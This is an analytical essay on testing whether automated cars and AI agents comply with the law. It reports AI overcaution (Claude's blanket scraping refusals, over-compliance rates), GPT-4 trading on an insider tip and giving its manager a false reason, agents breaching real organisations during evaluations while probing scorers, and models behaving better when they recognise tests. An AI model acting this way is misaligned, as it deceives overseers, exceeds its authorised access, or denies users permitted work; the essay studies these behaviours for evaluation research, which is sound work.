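In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States that were running a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Since October 2020 the software had let cars roll through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph, although American traffic law requires a full stop. According to Tesla's report to the US road-safety regulator, a car did this only if every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and removed it with a software update.

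Tesla designed its cars to break the law under certain conditions. Those conditions read like a carefully drafted exception, and a legislature could have passed something similar, but none had.

Waymo's robotaxis broke a rule that the company wanted them to follow. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. The regulator opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around such a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 similar incidents by late November, five of them after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received an update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry into the Austin incidents.

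Waymo's failure was an error, but it was more dangerous than Tesla's deliberate breaches because children may run out from behind a bus. Tesla could be certain of ending its breaches by deleting a feature, whereas Waymo had to make its cars handle a difficult scene correctly and then check whether they did.

### Who may authorise a departure

People who want machines to copy tolerated departures can point to what other drivers expect. Someone following a car may not expect it to stop completely where everyone else rolls through. On a motorway where the next lane carries 30 cars per mile at 75 mph, about 150 cars an hour will overtake a car that keeps to 70 mph. The Department for Transport records that one respondent to the British government's call for evidence warned that automated cars that seem too cautious might make human drivers more aggressive.

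Obeying a rule often causes little inconvenience, though. If an automated car keeps the drivers behind it to 30 mph instead of 33, each loses about 55 seconds over five miles, and the people who live along the road get the speed limit they were promised.

Scale is a strong reason not to program machines to depart from rules. If every recalled Tesla had rolled through one junction a day, the fleet would have made nearly 20 million rolling stops a year. An officer who lets a driver off has looked at one driver on one road, but a manufacturer that programs the same leniency excuses its own cars' violations in advance, on roads that nobody has looked at.

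Letting machines depart from a rule can also raise a problem of equality before the law. A driver who rolls past a stop sign in front of a police officer may get a ticket. If regulators accepted the same manoeuvre from cars programmed to do it, people who could afford those cars would in effect buy an exemption. Supporters of allowing the manoeuvre could reply that most human drivers who do it escape punishment, so a machine that always stops is under a stricter rule than they are. But a car has no claim to be treated as leniently as people, and stopping delays its passengers by only a few seconds.

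The objection about authority seems the most serious. A driver who creeps through a stuck red light can answer for that decision. When a company makes the same decision for 50,000 cars, it changes the rule for other road users without giving them a say. Ministers amended the white-line rule so that drivers could pass trial scooters, and a maker that thinks another rule is too strict can ask for a similar amendment. Its records of the times its cars waited for no good reason would be useful evidence. Amendments can take years, so until then a human supervisor, as in the German model, could deal with individual cases.

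Some emergencies allow no time to ask whether to depart from a rule. If a lorry with failed brakes is about to hit a car waiting at a red light, the car should move forward if the junction is clear, even if the light is still red. The designer can write this as a narrow rule modelled on Rule 2. It would apply only when there is immediate danger of death or serious injury, and would allow only the smallest departure that avoids the danger. The regulator should approve the wording before any car uses the rule, and the car should report each use as a possible breach.

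## Testing whether a machine obeys the law

A regulator who has approved a car's rules still needs evidence that the car follows them. Testers usually put the car through many real or simulated scenes and compare its actions with a list of correct answers. Whoever writes the list must decide what the law requires in each scene, so disagreements between theories of law affect the test as well as the car.

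### Where the correct answers come from

A *label* is the correct answer recorded for a scene. For variant B, the label states whether the car may cross the white line to pass a cyclist riding at 12 mph.

A positivist would take the label from the statutory text. Schedule 9 lets vehicles pass a cycle moving at no more than 10 mph, so the label is "unlawful". *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) labels a test of AI agents this way, citing EU legislation for each answer.

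A legal realist would prefer to predict what a court would decide. If the court knows the cyclist's speed, the label is again "unlawful". But a program trained on past cases would probably have few examples of cyclists at 12 mph, since hardly anyone measures a cyclist's speed or reports the driver. It might predict that such crossings have no legal consequences, which would confuse a lawful act with one that nobody prosecutes.

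A panel of lawyers suits interpretivism if each lawyer looks for the reading that best fits and justifies the law, and gives reasons. On Dworkin's view, a majority vote is only evidence of the right answer. The panel would probably all agree about the 12 mph case, but it might split over the cyclist who stops for three seconds.

Testers can also ask the public, as the Queensland team did when it compared its system with drivers' judgments. Drivers who have forgotten the 10 mph limit might call the crossing lawful if the road was clear. If 70 out of 100 said so, the majority label would be "lawful", although no source of law supports it. Public judgment is a better guide where the law refers to community standards, as in the Canadian test for obscenity.

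| Source of label | Theory it suits | Cyclist at 12 mph | Cyclist stopped for three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory text | Positivism | Unlawful | Lawful, if safe and necessary |
| Predicted ruling | Legal realism | Unlawful, if the court knows the speed | Uncertain |
| Expert panel | Interpretivism | Unlawful | Possibly split |
| Public judgment | None, unless the law refers to public standards | Possibly lawful | Possibly lawful |

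A natural lawyer would also want a moral check on the labels. Otherwise a test based on the address statute would mark an agent as correct for finding the families.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, and the car could lawfully and usefully pass in 100 of them. A car that never passes commits no violations and is right 90% of the time, but it misses all 100 chances to pass.

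The tester should therefore report two rates. *Under-compliance* is doing what the law forbids, and its rate is how often the machine acts in scenes where the law forbids the act. *Over-compliance* is refusing to do what the law allows when the task calls for it, and its rate is how often the machine refuses in scenes where the law permits the act. The table compares the first car with a second one that sometimes passes.

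| | Never passes | Sometimes passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful passes, out of 900 | 0 | 18 |
| Missed lawful passes, out of 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Correct overall | 90% | 97.2% |
| Under-compliance | 0% | 2% |
| Over-compliance | 100% | 10% |

The first car commits fewer violations, but the second has higher overall accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the mix of scenes. If half the scenes allowed a pass, the first car's accuracy would fall to 50% and the second's to 94%, although neither car had changed and the two separate rates would stay the same.

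They still don't show which car is better, because that depends on how dangerous the 18 unlawful passes were. Over-compliance is also usually lawful, since a car doesn't have to do everything the law permits. But a car that holds up traffic without good reason can break other rules. An agent that refuses ordinary lawful work also gives its users a reason to switch to a less careful one.

### Recognising a breach in somebody else's conduct

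Evaluators can ask a model whether some conduct is lawful, or they can give it a task and check whether it acts lawfully. Kolt and colleagues note that most evaluations measure legal ability and few measure compliance.

*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested models' ability to tell prohibited cases from permitted ones. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote 1,684 cases about the EU's AI Act and 1,012 about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It wrote one prohibited case and one permitted case for each chain of provisions. The score was the share of correct answers, so a model that answered "prohibited" every time would get only 50%.

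Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on this task and report average accuracy gains of 10.45% for the AI Act and 11.85% for the GDPR. But DeepSeek wrote both the training and test cases, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how DeepSeek writes a prohibited case.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used expert labels instead. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam monitoring. Three people with legal training rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the system in each extract complied with a given article of the AI Act. Ten models then rated the same extracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median on all but seven extracts. The weakest model, o3 mini, was too lenient, rating 54% of the extracts above the median and only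 2% below it.

These results matter for software that checks other people's compliance, but they don't show whether the same models would comply with the law while doing other tasks.

### Obeying the law during a task

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer et al., 2024) reports an early test of conduct in which GPT-4 made trades for a simulated investment firm. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs it traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason. The test used one artificial scenario and a model that developers have long since replaced, but it showed that a model could state a rule and break it in the same session.

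Lichkovski and colleagues tested whether AI agents break the law without being asked to. They wrote 60 ordinary office requests in six areas of law, including data protection, competition and discrimination, and automatically reworded them to produce 600. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the settings it chose when using a software tool. A program compared those settings with labels marking lawful and unlawful choices. Across seven models, the share of lawful actions ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The margins of error for these two models overlap slightly, so the ranking is uncertain.

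The scoring also discarded every trial in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, and in the worst category agents used it in only about 30% of trials. The test therefore can't measure over-compliance. An agent that acts lawfully in 15 of 100 trials and unlawfully in another 15 scores 50%, whether the remaining 70 were sensible refusals, needless refusals or malfunctions.

Two tests from 2026 avoid this problem in different ways. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) always made a lawful solution available. Agents had to choose a picture for a web page, merchandise or an investor pitch from a collection of 100 public-domain photographs and 100 copyrighted ones that looked much the same. They could tell which were which by reading each file's metadata. The eleven models completed over 98% of the tasks, so needless refusals can't have affected the results much.

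| Instructions | Seven proprietary models | Four open-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Respect copyright | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

The figures are the shares of tasks in which the agent or person chose a copyrighted picture. An agent that picked one picture at random from the whole collection would do so half the time, so without a reminder some of the models did no better than chance. The reminder improved every model, which suggests that the models could usually tell which pictures were copyrighted but often didn't check. Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the file information. In about 25 it had read the information but lost track of it or assumed that the user had already bought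 a licence. That assumption is sometimes reasonable when the picture is in the user's own project folder, so some lawyers might dispute counting those cases as violations.

Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, measured both kinds of error directly. They told agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the front pages of popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file specifying what automated visitors may fetch. The other 269 did not. When told only to scrape, five of the six models almost never refrained from scraping a prohibited site, and the sixth, Grok, refrained in 11% of cases.

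When the instruction included links to both documents, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but complied on only 14% of the prohibited sites. The team classified the 535 sampled violations for which agents gave a reason. In about 70% of these, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms, and in another 18.5% it had misread the terms. Many of these agents had consulted the law and applied it badly, so they need a different remedy from agents that never look or that knowingly disobey.

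The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why both rates are necessary:

| Added instruction | Under-compliance | Over-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the site's rules | 59.9% | 16.4% |
| Full text of the rules | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Full text, and comply with it | 17.6% | 6.7% |
| Ignore the site's rules | 0.3% | 98.5% |

When the user told Claude to ignore the rules, it refused nearly everything, so it did best when judged by violations alone. A car that never passes would likewise break no rules on passing. Imperial and colleagues read Claude's answers and found blanket refusals that did not consider whether the particular site banned scraping.

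When nobody mentioned the rules, people did better than the agents, but they did not distinguish the prohibited sites from the others very well. They declined to scrape 49% of the prohibited sites and 39% of the others. Participants had to decide whether to press a button, which may have made them suspicious of pressing it.

Most models in this test did better when given the text of the rules, but when Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant EU legislation, it made almost no difference. This may be because a website's terms often ban scraping explicitly, whereas a model has to work out what a general duty in EU law means for a particular setting in a software tool.

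The label "prohibited" also depends on a theory of law. It is based on what the website's documents state. For 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, only the terms of service contained the ban, and a court might not enforce those terms against every visitor. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), an American court held that Meta's terms did not bar a company from scraping public pages while logged out. A tester who predicted rulings instead of reading terms would probably have labelled some of these sites differently.

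### Breaches during the tests themselves

In 2026, AI developers' agents entered the systems of real organisations without authorisation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

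These incidents show that an agent can score well and still commit a serious breach, because a scorer that checks only whether the agent finished its task does not record what else the agent did. A score is also weak evidence if the agent could interfere with the scoring. The incidents do not show how often agents break the law in ordinary use.

Testers therefore need a record of everything the agent did, including actions outside the task. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a test that scores the full record of several agents working together. In its tasks, success conflicts with regulatory compliance, whereas an agent in *Copyright-Bench* could always achieve both. An agent might obey the law when it can still complete the task but break it when obeying means failing, so testers need both kinds of task.

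### When the experts disagree

The experts who labelled *AIReg-Bench* often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, a score Marino and colleagues call too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one consistently strict and the other lenient. Leaving them out would have raised the figure to 0.786, but the team kept them because it had not planned to exclude anyone.

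Three lawyers rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would be four points off, even though it matched one lawyer's rating.

Whether that model made a mistake depends on who is right about hard cases. If Dworkin is right, the experts' ratings are imperfect measurements of a correct answer. If Hart is right, there may be no correct answer yet, so the tester should not mark either answer wrong. Either way, the tester should publish the individual ratings as well as the median. Cases that divide the experts can go in a separate group, where the tester checks whether the machine takes a course that every reading of the law allows, such as waiting behind the paused cyclist.

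### When the law changes

A label can also become wrong after the test is finished. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 white-line scenes involve a cyclist riding between 10 and 12 mph, with crossing otherwise safe and necessary, and ministers then raise the limit to 12 mph. A car with updated rules would overtake the cyclist in all 40 scenes, and the old test would count 40 violations, giving it a worse score than a car whose maker had ignored the change.

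Court decisions can have the same effect. Imperial and colleagues cite a March 2026 ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. An appeal court set the ruling aside later that year, so anyone who had based a label on it would have to review the label. Websites can change their terms even more easily, without a court or a legislature.

Kolt and colleagues say that testers will need to update their tests regularly as the law changes. To make this practical, each label should record the provision or decision behind it and the date on which it was correct. The tester can then find every affected scene when an entry in the source register changes. The old labels remain useful for judging what a machine did before the change.

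### When the machine recognises the test

Kolt and colleagues mention that some models can recognise when they are in a safety test. If they behave better as a result, the test will underestimate how often they break the law. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test scenes and always obeys the law in those, but breaks it in 10% of the scenes it takes to be real. Its measured under-compliance is 2%, but its under-compliance in real use is 10%. Adding more scenes of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around the 2% estimate but would not bring it closer to 10%.

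A tester can look for this effect by running the same task with and without signs of a test, such as invented company names. But an agent may notice signs that the tester has missed, so testers also need records of real use, such as the Austin school district's count of Waymo cars that passed stopped buses.

A related problem is that a model may have seen the answers during training, so Lichkovski and colleagues published only a sample of their test. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels, so an independent lawyer should be able to inspect it.

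### What a credible claim would document

A maker that says its car "obeys the law" has said too little for anybody to check. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies could present a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence, and that independent organisations should test systems before and after release. For the white-line car, the second car in the earlier comparison, the documents might include:

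| What to document | White-line example |
|---|---|
| The law tested | Schedule 9, Part 7, paragraph 9, as revised to March 2026 |
| Source of labels | Statutory text, checked by three traffic lawyers, with their disagreements |
| System tested | Software version, sensors, thresholds and any separate legal filter |
| Scenes | 900 that forbid a pass and 100 that allow one, and how the testers chose them |
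| Results | Under-compliance 2%, over-compliance 10%, and the danger of each unlawful pass |
| Conduct outside the task | Full logs, including other traffic offences |
| Recognition of tests | Results with and without signs of a test, and a comparison with real journeys |
| After release | Reported breaches, and who outside the company can inspect the records |

For a software agent, the entry for the system would also have to list the instructions it received and the tools it could use. The copyright and scraping tests show that adding one sentence can change the result by tens of percentage points, so a result obtained with a reminder to obey the law is weak evidence of how an agent behaves without one.

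The claim should also state how much uncertainty remains. If a car committed no violations in 900 forbidding scenes, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.33%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that met a million such scenes a year would commit about 3,300 violations. This calculation assumes that the test scenes resemble the ones the fleet will meet, which the maker has to show separately. The regulator should decide whether such a rate is low enough. The maker should repeat the test whenever the law or the car's software changes in a way that could affect the result.
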